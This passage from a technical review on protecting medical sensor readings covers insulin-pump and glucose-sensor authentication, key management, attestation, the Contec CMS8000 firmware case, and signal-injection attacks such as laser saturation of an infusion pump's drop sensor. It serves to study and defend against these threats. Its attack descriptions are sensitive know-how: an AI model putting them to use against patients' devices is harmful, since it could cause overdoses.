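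A manufacturer can add its own authentication on top of Bluetooth, and several appear to do so. Dexcom's G7 manual says the sensor uses Bluetooth Low Energy and tells wearers not to pair it in public. This may be ordinary caution, but it is consistent with a link being most exposed during pairing. A patent application on USPTO.report describes a glucose sensor that pairs through password-authenticated key exchange. Both devices use a short code to agree on a long key, and an eavesdropper can't test guesses at the code later. An attacker has to guess during a live pairing attempt, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each time if the code has four digits. Another patent, Goveda's *EP 4740858 A2*, skips that step when the phone is close to the sensor. Neither patent document shows that a product on the market works this way.

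Independent developers' notes on GitHub mention elliptic-curve key agreement and AES-128 authenticated encryption for Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3. A user who reverse-engineered Medtronic's newer devices reports on the RECESSIM Wiki that they run the company's own handshake over Bluetooth. These are outsiders' accounts, but they are more specific than anything in Niu and Lam's product list.

There is also some evidence of weaknesses in pumps newer than the recalled ones. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-32537* (2022) describes a flaw that could let a skilled person nearby learn parts of Medtronic's pairing protocol while a pump is pairing. The vulnerability database GCVE lists the affected pumps as the MiniMed 620G, 630G, 640G and 670G.

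Bellon, Snoeren and Stefan, in *Hacking for Fun and Glucose*, extracted the software of a Tandem t:slim X2 pump and found AES encryption functions that no other part of the code appeared to call. This doesn't establish whether the pump encrypts its messages, because the program they examined runs on the main processor, while a separate chip handles Bluetooth. They also acknowledge that the code may call the functions in a way their tool couldn't trace. They have stronger grounds for criticizing the rules, because the FDA requires "secure" pairing for such pumps but doesn't define the word.

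A protected link can also be bypassed. Munro (2025), in *Leaked data. Continuous glucose monitoring*, reports an open cloud store where users' glucose data could be edited, and warns that a false entry could have led a closed-loop system to overdose someone. The company secured the store quickly. An overdose could have happened only if the system took its readings from the cloud, and many AID systems receive them directly from the sensor.

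### What the protection costs

Because a sensor has a small battery, researchers have proposed several ways to authenticate its messages using little energy. The table compares the main ones, drawn largely from Niu and Lam's review.

| Scheme | Energy | Added length | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling code, as in garage-door openers | Low | An encrypted counter | One shared secret key |
| AES-128 with a MAC | Moderate | A tag, commonly 4 to 16 bytes | Two shared secret keys |
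| ForkAE, which encrypts and authenticates in one operation | Lower than AES-128 | A second encrypted block | One shared secret key |
| RSA signature with a 1,024-bit key | High | 128 bytes | A private key on the device and a public key for the receiver |
| Body-coupled communication | Low | None | None for the channel itself |

The shared key in AES and ForkAE has to stay secret because anyone who learns it can forge readings, though Niu and Lam sometimes call it a "public key".

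Rolling codes are the weakest of these schemes. They stop simple replays but don't provide strong authentication, and researchers have broken KeeLoq, a common version. RSA adds too much data to each reading. A signature from a 1,024-bit key takes 128 bytes, while a glucose value fits in two, and a key of that length is too short by current standards. It makes more sense to use public-key methods only at pairing and a shared key for the readings that follow.

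With AES, radio transmission affects energy use more than computation does. Marín Fàbregas and colleagues found that authentication used more energy than encryption, because the tag makes each message longer. They compensated by sending shorter and less frequent messages. ForkAE reduces the computation but still requires sending the extra block.

For a glucose sensor, though, authentication would use very little energy. Siddiqi and Strydis (2019) compared the energy an implant uses for one authentication session, including the radio, under four versions of the cipher. Each version used roughly 80 microjoules or less. At 288 sessions a day, that would be at most about 0.23 joules in ten days, or 0.02% of the energy in a small coin cell that holds 100 milliamp-hours at 3 volts. A glucose sensor has different hardware, but even ten times as much energy would be only about 0.2% of the cell.

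Energy is a bigger concern in an implant that has to run for years, because a stranger could drain the battery with repeated requests. Niu and Lam describe a design in which a separate processor runs on energy harvested from the radio signal until the other device has authenticated itself.

Body-coupled communication, which Li and colleagues proposed alongside rolling codes, sends the signal through the wearer's body so that it is hard to pick up from a distance. Movement and differences in conductivity can disrupt it. Visible light also limits a message to a short range, but obstacles and bright rooms interfere with it. Both methods show that a device is close, which is useful during pairing, but an attacker can also be close, for example on a crowded train. Fingerprints and voice recognition identify the person, but a sleeping wearer cannot provide them every five minutes.

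### Keys are the hard part

All the strong schemes depend on getting the right key to each device and keeping it secret. ERNW's *Safety Impact of Vulnerabilities in Insulin Pumps* reports weak key generation, insecure transmission of keys and a weak authentication mechanism, and a sound cipher can't make up for any of these.

Disposable sensors multiply the problem, because someone who wears ten-day sensors pairs a new one about 36 times a year, and each pairing gives an attacker another chance. Each sensor needs its own key. Putting the same key in every sensor would avoid the exposure during pairing, but anyone who extracted it from a used sensor could forge readings for all wearers. An individual key can come from a printed code, a certificate signed by the manufacturer, or physical variations in the chip. A company server can also issue it, which is how the user on the RECESSIM Wiki describes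 Medtronic's newer devices. This lets the company block a stolen device, but the company could also cut off a patient who depends on their device.

A lost phone still holds the key. With a disposable sensor, the exposure ends when the sensor expires, but a pump lasts for years and needs a way to revoke old phones. The wearer also has to be able to pair a new phone before the sensor expires, or they lose a working sensor. But if the sensor accepts any phone, an attacker can take it over. Requiring a printed code solves this, provided the wearer hasn't thrown the code away with the packaging.

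In an emergency, medical staff may need access to a device whose key they don't have. Niu and Lam cite a 2023 protocol, APSec, that brings a third party into the authentication for this reason. The problem is less serious for worn devices such as pumps, since staff can test the patient's blood and take the pump off, but they can't remove an implanted defibrillator in an ambulance. One common proposal is to give access to anyone who can hold a reader against the patient's body, which would let in an abusive partner as well as a paramedic.

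### Patients who want to read their own devices

Strong authentication also shuts out some people who mean no harm. Hackaday's *Homebrew Pancreas Gets 30 Minutes of Fame* (2018) describes patients who built their own AID systems around old Medtronic pumps, which was possible only because those pumps had an insecure radio link. Researchers told Medtronic about the weakness in 2011, and the company closed it in later models. Ben West, a programmer with diabetes, spent five years working out the old protocol so that patients could control their pumps.

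Manufacturers and regulators have good reasons to limit access. An untested app can give a dangerous dose even without an attacker, and as Niu and Lam note, no party is accountable for it when something goes wrong. In its 2019 warning, the FDA advised owners of the affected pumps to connect them only to Medtronic devices and software. Dexcom's *Commitment to security* says the company aims to restrict its products to "only authorized users and applications". Joel Zonszein, a diabetes specialist quoted in Medical Xpress' *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked* (2019), adds that home-made systems could be at risk because their builders share the designs online. This last argument is weak, because a well-designed system, such as the published AES standard, stays safe when its design is public as long as its keys are secret.

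Users reply that some of the locks don't protect them. flameeyes.blog's *FreeStyle Libre 2* (2020) began an attempt to decode the protocol between Abbott's Libre 2 reader and its computer software, after Abbott had sent GitHub a copyright notice. flameeyes.blog's *And Finally, FreeStyle Libre 2 Support* (2023) argues from the design of the handshake that the encryption serves only to hinder reverse engineering. This argument infers a motive from a technical detail, so it isn't conclusive, but the link does run over a USB cable, which an attacker can't reach by radio. The user on the RECESSIM Wiki complains that Medtronic's apps won't run on certain phones and lack features.

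Users also soon find ways around the locks. AndroidAPS's *Freestyle Libre 3*, a guide for users of an open-source AID app, explains how to get readings from the sensor through an unofficial app called Juggluco, which can also start a new sensor. The sensor's protection then ends at Juggluco, and the dosing app has to trust whatever Juggluco passes on. Users wouldn't need this workaround if the manufacturer offered a supported way to read the sensor.

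A system can also check parts that it doesn't trust. In a bench test of *GlucOS*, researchers attached an Omnipod DASH pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver, the software that passes commands to the pump, to add, drop and change commands. The system detected every manipulation with no false alarms. This check protects the dose command rather than the reading, but it shows that a mixed system can have its own safeguards.

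Much of the dispute comes from using a shared key, because a manufacturer that gives the key to a patient's app also lets that app forge readings. If the sensor used digital signatures instead, any app the patient chose could verify readings without being able to forge them. The sensor could still encrypt its readings for privacy, with a separate key that the patient controls. A typical elliptic-curve signature adds 64 bytes to each message, which a sensor that transmits every five minutes could probably handle. Signatures wouldn't settle which apps should be allowed to give insulin, but they would let patients see their own glucose readings without weakening the check on where those readings came from.

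## Proving which device and software produced a reading

A valid tag or signature shows only that whoever made it had the right key. The sensor's firmware has that key, so an attacker who changes the firmware can make it sign a false value. Suppose the altered firmware measures 130 mg/dL, adds 40 and signs 170. The pump accepts the reading because it comes from the expected sensor with a correct tag, a new counter value and the current time. Saito (2025), in *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain*, warns that a compromised sensor can send false values that are still "cryptographically well-formed".

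Attestation addresses this gap by having the device produce signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. The receiver checks this evidence before relying on the readings.

### How a device proves what it is running

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a common architecture for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published it. The attester is the device that has to prove its state, here the glucose sensor. The verifier examines the attester's evidence and could be a server that the manufacturer runs. The relying party, here the pump, acts on the verifier's verdict. An endorser vouches for the device's hardware and keys, and a reference value provider supplies the values that approved software should produce. The manufacturer typically does both jobs. One machine can also combine roles, so a pump could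 do its own verifying.

The sensor starts collecting evidence of which software it is running when it powers on, in a process called measured boot. A small program in read-only memory computes and records a hash of the next program, the bootloader, before starting it. The bootloader then does the same for the main firmware. A modified program can't hide its own hash, because the previous program recorded that hash before starting it.

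On many computers the hashes go into a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys. As *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring computer firmware, explains, software can't simply overwrite the TPM's registers. It can only add to them:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

Changing one byte of the firmware therefore gives a different final value. Malicious software that starts later can add measurements, but it can't find one that returns the register to an approved value.

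The verifier can then check the device:

1. It sends the device a nonce.
2. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with an attestation key that never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine device, then checks the signature and the nonce.
4. It compares the register values with those of approved firmware.
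5. If they match, it issues a signed result, which the pump checks before accepting readings.

With a TPM, the third step requires an extra check because the manufacturer's certificate covers the chip's permanent endorsement key, which can't sign these reports. The chip has to create a separate attestation key to sign them, and the verifier must confirm that both keys belong to the same chip. Otherwise an attacker could sign a report with a key made in ordinary software.

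The signed report shows the pump which software the sensor started with, but nothing yet connects a particular reading to that report. The firmware can make this connection by creating a new key pair, putting the public key in the signed report, and signing each reading with the private key. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) analyses a scheme of this kind, in which the receiver first checks that a public key belongs to a program with the expected hash and then checks that the matching private key signed the value. This works only if no other program on the device can use the private key.

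An insulin pump also has to work when it loses its internet connection. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the pump forwards the sensor's evidence to the verifier and waits for a result, which won't arrive if the verifier is unreachable. In their passport model, the sensor gets a signed result in advance and passes it to the pump. The two can then work offline overnight, but the result may be out of date by the time the pump receives it.

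A device can also pass attestation and still be the wrong one for the job. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that doesn't want every healthy laptop of a certain make on its network. Similarly, the pump must still accept only the sensor its wearer paired.

### Designs for trusted sensors

Much of the early work concerned phones, whose owners may have reasons to falsify a location or a photo. Saroiu and Wolman (2010) proposed two designs in *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, and explained the difference between them in a 2014 patent, *Trusted sensors*. The first uses the phone's TPM and a virtualised environment to keep the code that handles the sensor apart from the ordinary operating system. The recipient has to trust the software that maintains this separation and the connection between the sensor and the processor. The second builds trusted computing functions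 into the sensor, which signs its own readings. The recipient no longer has to trust the phone, but still depends on the sensor's chip and its maker, and every sensor needs extra hardware. Wolman, Saroiu and Bahl (2010) applied the idea to medicine in *Using Trusted Sensors to Monitor Patients' Habits*.

Processing a signed raw reading, even for a good reason, means the signature no longer matches. *Toward Trustworthy Mobile Sensing* (Gilbert et al., 2010) describes a platform meant to let phone owners reduce the detail in their data for privacy without losing proof of where it came from. The platform uses a TPM to attest the software that collects and processes the data. Glucose sensors need something similar, because a glucose value is already the product of filtering and calibration. But the recipient then has to trust all of the attested software, and a bug in it could produce a wrong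 value with a valid attestation report.

Approved software can also give wrong values if someone changes its settings. For example, an attacker who alters a glucose sensor's calibration constants leaves the firmware's hash unchanged. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues built a system whose attestation covers the sensor's configuration as well as its code (*Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors*, 2012). The recipient must still trust the isolated environment that produces the report and know which settings are right for that sensor. If sensors are calibrated individually, the recipient needs a separate expected value for each unit. This kind of tampering has been demonstrated on drones. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which injected commands changed the operating modes and sampling rates of drone sensors.

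Many later designs use a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates selected programs and their data from the main operating system. A phone could run a dosing algorithm there, out of reach of ordinary malware. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) recommends attestation in both directions for sensitive data, so that the sensor also checks the program receiving its readings.

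These environments depend on correct access rules, and these rules have been wrong in real products. Noori and Shepherd describe a flaw in Qualcomm's environment that let one trusted program read data from a sensor connection that another had opened. On some NXP chips, insecure settings let ordinary software bypass the memory protection. *Plug-n-Trust* (Sorber, Shin and colleagues, 2012) avoids relying on the phone's processor for medical data from worn sensors by moving the processing to a removable smart card, so the recipient has to trust the card and its program instead.

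An isolated program can also sign a false value that reached it from outside. *IoT Notary* (2021) describes a system that keeps signed logs of sensor data inside an isolated environment, because its designers assume that the sensors are too weak to produce verifiable logs themselves. The designers also assume that the controller has identified each sensor correctly. A hospital gateway built this way would prove that nobody changed the data after it arrived, but nothing about the sensors.

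Formal methods can reduce the remaining doubt about software. Rousseau and colleagues proved that a model of a trusted sensor component keeps certain security properties even when it runs alongside arbitrary hostile code, and a computer checked every step. The proof assumes that the processor behaves like the model, so a manufacturing fault or design error in a real chip could undermine the result.

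Small microcontrollers often lack a full trusted execution environment. APEX, a 2020 design that Noori and Shepherd discuss, lets them prove that a particular program ran and produced the reported output, even if an attacker controls the other software. This proof of execution is a stronger guarantee than measured boot, which proves only which program the device loaded. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) presents VERSA, a design by some of the APEX researchers in which a formally verified hardware monitor lets only authorised routines read the sensor. With both designs, the recipient has to trust the hardware and the measuring program, since a faulty program can run exactly as written and still give the wrong glucose value.

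All of these designs need a secret key in the device, and an attacker with a used sensor and enough equipment may try to read that key from the chip's memory. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. One common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Tiny manufacturing variations make most cells settle the same way each time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The device derives its key from this pattern whenever it needs the key.

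PUF designs need error correction because the pattern isn't perfectly stable. If each of 128 bits had a 5% chance of flipping, the chip would reproduce all of them correctly only about once in 700 attempts. Saito adds that one such system depends on stable environmental conditions and on secure enrolment, in which the maker first records the device's response. A PUF also doesn't protect against bad firmware. If the firmware can use the chip to sign a value, it can use it to sign a false one, however well the chip protects the key.

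### SensorGuard-RV

Noori and Shepherd tried to remove ordinary software from the first part of the path. Their prototype, SensorGuard-RV, runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with circuits that developers can rearrange, and uses a processor based on the open RISC-V architecture.

At start-up, trusted firmware sets up the sensor and then activates a one-time switch that connects the sensor to a fixed hardware controller until the next reset. After that, software can request a reading, but it can't change the sensor's settings or see its raw output. If software could see the raw output, it could copy each value while the controller was encrypting it.

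The controller reads the sensor, then encrypts and tags the value before any software can access it. A four-byte value becomes a 24-byte packet, with four bytes of encrypted data, a four-byte sequence number and a 16-byte tag. Ordinary software carries the packet through memory to the processor, where a new instruction checks the tag and the sequence number. The instruction places the decrypted value in a register, where the processor can work on it, only if both are correct. If the tag is wrong, the instruction returns zero, which could also be a real reading, so the program has to check a separate status flag.

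The hardware stores the key where no software can read it. The hardware also generates a new random number each time it starts, so packets from before a restart fail the check.

A protected reading takes 51.9 microseconds, most of it spent getting data from the sensor. The encryption and decryption engines account for 30 of the 5,191 processor cycles. The prototype handled 10,000 readings in a row without a failure and was 5.3% faster than a version that read the sensor through ordinary software. Besides adding encryption, the prototype replaced slow software with dedicated hardware. Noori and Shepherd didn't test that change separately, so the result doesn't show that encryption made the prototype faster. Either speed is far more than enough for a glucose sensor that reports every few minutes.

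They confirmed on the FPGA that the instruction rejects packets with altered or incomplete tags. Their reported tests don't include replayed packets, so only the design supports the claim of replay protection. They also acknowledge that their implementation, unlike VERSA's, has not been formally verified.

Power is a bigger concern than speed. Protection raises the whole system's estimated power draw from 118 to 368 milliwatts (mW). A 100 milliamp-hour coin cell could run the protected prototype for about 49 minutes and the unprotected version for about two and a half hours. To last ten days on that cell, a wearable would have to average 1.25 mW or less, including its radio.

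This FPGA uses too much power for a small wearable, but the design might still work on a different chip. The power figures are estimates from the chip maker's design software, and Noori and Shepherd took no measurements on the board. Nearly all of the increase is dynamic power, which circuits use when they switch, so stopping the clock between readings could save most of it. If the FPGA drew the extra 250 mW only during the 51.9 microseconds, each reading would use about 13 microjoules more. A sensor that took a reading every ten seconds for ten days would use about 1.1 joules for protection, or 0.1% of the cell's energy. The FPGA would still draw about 99 mW with its circuits idle, so a wearable would need a purpose-built low-power chip. That chip would have to keep its protected state during sleep, because a reset ends the controller's ownership of the sensor and the firmware would have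 to set everything up again.

The prototype also used an accelerometer, which measures movement, and protected two of its three axes. Such an accelerometer sends numbers over a digital connection, but a glucose electrode produces a tiny current, so a medical version would have to bring the amplifier and converter inside the protected hardware. Noori and Shepherd assume that the sensor and its wiring are sound, and exclude physical attacks and changes to the measured quantity.

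SensorGuard-RV protects a reading only as far as the register. The processor's most privileged software receives the decrypted value, and Noori and Shepherd assume that this software runs as written. If an attacker has changed it, the software can receive a verified reading of 130 and send 170 to the pump. SensorGuard-RV doesn't attest that software, so a product would also need secure boot, which blocks unapproved firmware from starting, and some form of attestation for the pump to check.

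Less privileged software can't forge a packet, but it can delay one, and the sequence number doesn't reveal the delay. Noori and Shepherd list a time limit as future work, and it would be essential for insulin dosing.

### When the maker's own firmware is the problem

Attestation compares a device's software with an approved version, which helps only if the approved version is trustworthy. The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made patient monitor that tracks heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure and other vital signs in hospitals, clinics and homes. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports that all three firmware versions the agency analyzed contain a function that contacts a fixed internet address belonging to a university, copies program files from it and overwrites the monitor's own files. The function doesn't check where the files came from or whether anyone has altered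 them, and it keeps no record of what it replaced.

Two of the three versions were patches that Contec had sent to CISA before release. The later patch left the network connection off at start-up, but the function switched it back on. The monitor also sent patient data to the same address.

Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* disputes that this was a hidden backdoor. The security company's researchers found the address in the monitor's manuals, which tell hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring server. The monitor would then fetch updates from inside the hospital, but on a network not set up this way it would look for them on the public internet. The researchers could start the update only by pressing a button while the monitor was booting, and they found no server offering files at the address.

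CISA had judged the function very unlikely to be an update mechanism, but its later advisory, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, states that the function starts when someone tries to update the device from its menu. This supports Claroty's view that the cause was careless design, although CISA still classifies the function as hidden. The danger is the same whether the function was careless or deliberate. Claroty's researchers had shown in 2022 that they could take over a monitor by impersonating the address, and their demonstration included fake vital signs. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) reports no known incidents or injuries.

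If these monitors had supported attestation, a new monitor would have passed despite the flaw in its firmware, because Contec would have supplied both the firmware and the reference values. If someone had then used the flaw to install other programs, the hashes would have changed at the next start, and the verifier would have rejected the monitor as long as the measurements covered the replaced files.

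A verifier can get its reference values from someone other than the manufacturer. A hospital could accept only firmware that an independent laboratory had examined, and after CISA's warning it could have removed every CMS8000 version from its list. This is probably the best answer to the problem, but it is expensive. A hash identifies a program but doesn't measure its quality, so someone has to examine the firmware itself, and do so again for every update. CISA began its analysis of the CMS8000 only after an outside researcher had reported a vulnerability and unusual network traffic.

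Whoever controls the list of approved software hashes also decides which software patients may use. If someone builds an open-source dosing app from its code, perhaps with small changes, the resulting program's hash won't be on any manufacturer's list. In the IETF architecture, the verifier's owner sets the policy, so patients could approve their own app only if they controlled the verifier or its owner gave them that option.

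Attestation could be more useful for identifying a device's maker. Resellers sell the CMS8000 under other names, including Epsimed MN-120. If Contec had put a signed certificate in each monitor's hardware, a hospital could have recognised the relabelled ones. The maker's identity has since become a political issue. IANS's *US Senator calls for ban on federal healthcare funds* (2026) reports that Senator Rick Scott, citing the Contec case, wants to cut federal health funding to hospitals and clinics that buy devices from Chinese companies. If Claroty is right that the cause was a mistake, such a ban would not address devices from other countries with the same mistake.

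Contec's patch, which the FDA announced in July 2025, removes the monitor's networking. This stops outside files from reaching the monitor over the network, but also makes it useless to any automated system that needs its readings. The FDA advises staff to check whether the displayed vital signs match the patient's actual condition, which they can do without trusting the firmware.

### Supply chains, withdrawn approval and later changes

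Attestation also relies on the factory. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to give a device its key. The manufacturer can generate the key outside the device and copy it in, but anyone who sees the key while it is being copied can forge evidence. If the device generates the key itself, the private key never has to leave the device. The factory must still certify the right public key, because an attacker who substitutes their own gets a certificate for it.

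This is harder in an automated insulin delivery system, because its sensor, algorithm and pump may come from three companies. Each part needs its own evidence, and the verifier needs reference values from every maker. *RFC 9711* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues) defines a standard format for signed claims about a device, which could spare a pump maker from supporting a different report for every sensor. A common format doesn't determine whose approval the pump should accept, or who tells the pump maker when a sensor's firmware changes. If the new reference values arrive late, the pump will reject sensors that have installed a legitimate update.

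Approval also has to be reversible. If a manufacturer finds a serious flaw and removes a firmware version from the approved list, a sensor that received a 24-hour result just before the removal can keep using it for almost a day. One-hour results would shorten the exposure, but a pump that lost its connection overnight would run out of valid results while the wearer slept. Birkholz and colleagues leave the time limit to whoever sets the policy. For insulin, the shortest limit is not necessarily the safest, because losing automated dosing also carries risks.

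Software can also change after the device has passed its check. A glucose sensor may start once and run for ten days. Suppose it starts on Monday, an attacker exploits a bug in the running firmware on Wednesday, and the verifier sends a new nonce on Thursday. The security chip signs Monday's hashes together with Thursday's nonce, and the verifier finds that both match what it expects. It misses the attack because the nonce proves only that the signature is recent, and the hashes were measured two days before the attack.

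Such bugs can occur in the code that handles the sensor. Noori and Shepherd cite a 2026 Bosch advisory about a flaw in its sensor software that could let a malformed response from a fake or compromised sensor chip corrupt the memory of the device reading it. Measured boot wouldn't reveal the bad chip either, because it measures the programs the processor loads, not the parts connected to the processor.

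Restarting the sensor produces new measurements and clears malware held only in working memory, but the attacker can return if the bug hasn't been fixed. A proof of execution for each reading, as in APEX, narrows the gap much further because it covers the run that produced the value. Birkholz and colleagues accept that some gap always remains, since a device can change immediately after producing its evidence.

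Someone who steals a sensor's key can also sign false readings with old dates, which could mislead anyone who later investigates an overdose. Saito addresses this by recording evidence of the readings while the key is still secure. The sensor signs a reading at regular checkpoints and sends its hash to a separate service. The service combines many hashes into one and writes that to a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to change. Someone who steals the key later can't add readings to the earlier record.

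Each reading also contains the hash of the one before it and of another further back, so a few lost messages don't break the chain. If the second hash comes from three readings back, the chain survives two losses in a row. In simulations with 10,000 readings, linking back more than about ten readings brought little extra benefit. An investigator could use such a record to establish what the sensor reported before an overdose, but if the firmware was already compromised that day, the record would preserve the false readings.

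## Detecting interference before a reading becomes digital

Every defence described so far starts with a digital reading, but the voltage behind that reading may already be wrong. If a sensor's voltage is proportional to glucose and 130 mg/dL produces 0.1 volts, someone who adds 0.03 volts raises that reading to about 170 mg/dL. The sensor then signs the altered reading with its genuine key.

Researchers use the term signal injection for attacks that interfere with a sensor reading before it becomes digital, whether through sound, light or electromagnetic waves. Yan, Shin and colleagues warn in *SoK* that these attacks pose significant risks to safety-critical systems that make automated decisions from sensor readings.

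### How sensors respond to the wrong signal

*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later survey with the same short title, sorts the known attacks by the physics behind them. A sensor's designer intends the output y to depend on the measured quantity x as y = f(x), but real parts also respond in other ways. If the signal is of the right kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, the output follows a different function, f′(x). For example, a microphone built for audible sound also responds to ultrasound. Energy of the wrong kind, z, adds an unwanted term g(z) to the output. A laser of varying brightness can make some microphones record speech that nobody spoke. Manufacturers test sensors mostly with the signals they are meant to measure, so datasheets usually omit these other responses.

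Saturation is the simplest case of f′(x). Above a certain input, the output stops rising, so it no longer reflects real changes in x. A driver facing bright headlights can miss a pedestrian for much the same reason.

Wires cause a different problem because they also act as antennas. Electromagnetic waves produce a voltage in a wire, most strongly when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long. The wire between a glucose electrode and its amplifier carries a tiny current, so even a small addition can affect the reading. But the wire is also very short, which makes it a poor antenna for most radio signals. Xiao and colleagues suspect that small size is also why radio attacks rarely succeed against microscopic motion sensors.

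A rapidly alternating voltage should average out to nothing, and a filter should remove it. That fails if the amplifier isn't perfectly linear. Its output then contains a small term proportional to the square of the input. For an interfering wave A cos(ωt), that term is

a(A cos ωt)² = aA²/2 + (aA²/2) cos(2ωt)

where a is a small constant. The filter removes the second part, which alternates even faster than the original wave. The first part is constant, so it passes through as a steady shift in the reading. Firmware that drops the highest and lowest samples, as Medtronic's early glucose sensor did, wouldn't help, because every sample is wrong by the same amount.

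The converter can add errors of its own through aliasing. It samples the voltage at fixed intervals, and a wave that repeats in step with the sampling gives the same value every time, just as a spinning wheel can appear to stand still on film. A filter in front of the converter normally prevents this, but no filter blocks unwanted frequencies completely, so a strong enough signal can get through.

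### Infrared light and infusion pumps

The clearest medical demonstration is the infusion-pump experiment mentioned earlier. In *This ain't your dose*, Park, Son and colleagues tested two commercial pumps that push fluid through a tube with motor-driven fingers. A clip-on sensor counts the drops falling through a small chamber. An infrared lamp shines across the chamber at a receiver, and each drop briefly dims the light.

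The researchers pointed an infrared laser at the receiver. The extra light saturated it, so falling drops no longer changed the signal and the count stopped. The first pump sped up in response, to about 180 millilitres an hour. Switching the laser on and off slowed the pump down, because its software checked only for a sudden fall in the signal compared with its recent average and so counted each switch-off as a drop.

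The first pump sounded an alarm if the drops stopped for too long. The researchers avoided this by following each period of saturation with enough fake drops to bring the total back to normal.

The researchers ran each test for ten minutes and repeated it five times. Set to 30 millilitres an hour, the first pump should have delivered 5 millilitres but delivered about 18. The abstract gives the overall range as 0.65 to 3.33 times the intended amount, but 18 millilitres is 3.6 times, and the introduction puts the lowest delivery at about 45% below normal, or 0.55 times. At 60 millilitres an hour the attack roughly doubled the delivery, and at 90 saturation had no effect. The second pump kept its speed when the laser saturated its sensor, so the researchers could only make it deliver too little. It raised no alarm at any rate of fake drops they tried.

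The first pump had enough information to detect the overdose. Park and colleagues point out that the motor's speed also gives the infusion rate precisely. If the motor is running at 180 millilitres an hour while the drop count indicates 30, one of the two readings must be wrong, and the pump could stop or raise an alarm. They also suggest an upper limit on brightness, since the receiver gets the most light from its own lamp when no drop is passing, and anything brighter must come from elsewhere. This might need only a software change, as long as the receiver can register light brighter than its lamp's normal level.

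Existing safety rules didn't cover this case. The researchers cite requirements under which a pump with a flow sensor must sound an alarm if the flow exceeds the setting by more than 10% for over 15 minutes. That protects the patient from a faulty pump, but only if the sensor is accurate.

### False brain waves and false pulses

Radio waves can change a sensor's reading without a clear line of sight to the sensor. In 2013 Foo Kune and colleagues used them to alter the sensor readings of implanted defibrillators, according to *Injected and Leaked* (2026). Park and colleagues add that such a signal can trigger a shock or prevent one the patient needs.

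Electroencephalography (EEG) is an obvious target because it records brain activity as voltages of a few millionths of a volt. Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, placed electrodes on a watermelon, which has a conductive surface like a scalp, and aimed an antenna at it from about a metre away. They then scaled the recorded interference and added it to 125 stored EEG segments, 25 of which contained seizures.

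Six seizure-detection models classified 96.8% to 99.2% of clean segments correctly. When the researchers injected noise in the same frequency band as one type of brain wave, accuracy fell to between 20% and 67.2%. Two of the models labelled every segment a seizure.

The published scores imply that none of the six models missed a seizure under the brain-wave noise and that all the extra errors were false alarms. The test therefore doesn't support the paper's warning that an attack could also hide a genuine seizure. False alarms could still hurt a patient, though, if a device gave treatment for each one. The experiment also didn't fully reproduce a real attack, because nobody was wearing the electrodes and the researchers set the interference strength in software.

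In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) took control of working systems by using radio to inject false brain waves into three types of EEG equipment, from research-grade to consumer. They could enter any character on a virtual keyboard, crash a drone that the user was meant to steer by thought, and make a meditation app report that the user was calm when they weren't.

Pulse sensors measure how blood flow changes the light that skin reflects or lets through. *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (Speth, Vance et al., 2021) describes fooling a camera-based pulse sensor with LEDs near the face, whose flicker people could hardly see. The same method made the sensor detect a strong pulse from a 3D-printed mask. *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) describes a low-cost liquid-crystal device that imitates the signal a pulse sensor normally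 measures.

For pressure sensors, Xiao and colleagues list a laser attack that needed a fixed installation costing more than $10,000. They also expect flexible wearable sensors to be vulnerable, because designers often leave out shielding to save weight. None of these medical demonstrations involved a glucose sensor.

### Switching the sensor off at random moments

Park and colleagues recommended a defence for their drop sensor called PyCRA, short for physical challenge-response authentication. It first appeared in 2015, and Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, give a fuller account. PyCRA is for active sensors, which send out energy and measure what comes back. The object they measure can only return that energy and can't produce any. The sensor can therefore test its surroundings:

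1. It picks a random moment and switches off its emitter.
2. It measures what still arrives at the receiver.
3. If a signal remains, it reports an attack.
4. It switches the emitter back on within milliseconds, so that normal measurement hardly suffers.

The receiver in the drop sensor should register no light when the lamp is off. The laser in the pump experiment was not synchronized with the lamp, so its light would still have reached the receiver and PyCRA would have detected it.

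A more careful attacker monitors the emitter and stops sending the false signal when the emitter stops. But no equipment can react instantly, and the random timing prevents the attacker from preparing, so the false signal continues briefly after the real one ends.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, which could hide the attacker's delay. PyCRA therefore predicts the fade from a model of the sensor and calculates

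g = average of (measured signal − predicted signal)²

during the silence. It reports an attack if g exceeds a threshold based on normal noise. In one example, the attacker's signal faded in 2 milliseconds and the sensor's own took 35, but PyCRA still detected the attack.

The attacker also has to work out when the silence ends. PyCRA makes this harder by bringing the emitter back at reduced strength, so that its signal is difficult to tell from noise. If the emitter returns at half strength, the attacker needs four times as long to be equally sure that it is back on. An attacker who resumes too early exposes the attack. If the chance of this is 1% per challenge, PyCRA has at least a 63% chance of detecting the attack within 100 challenges.

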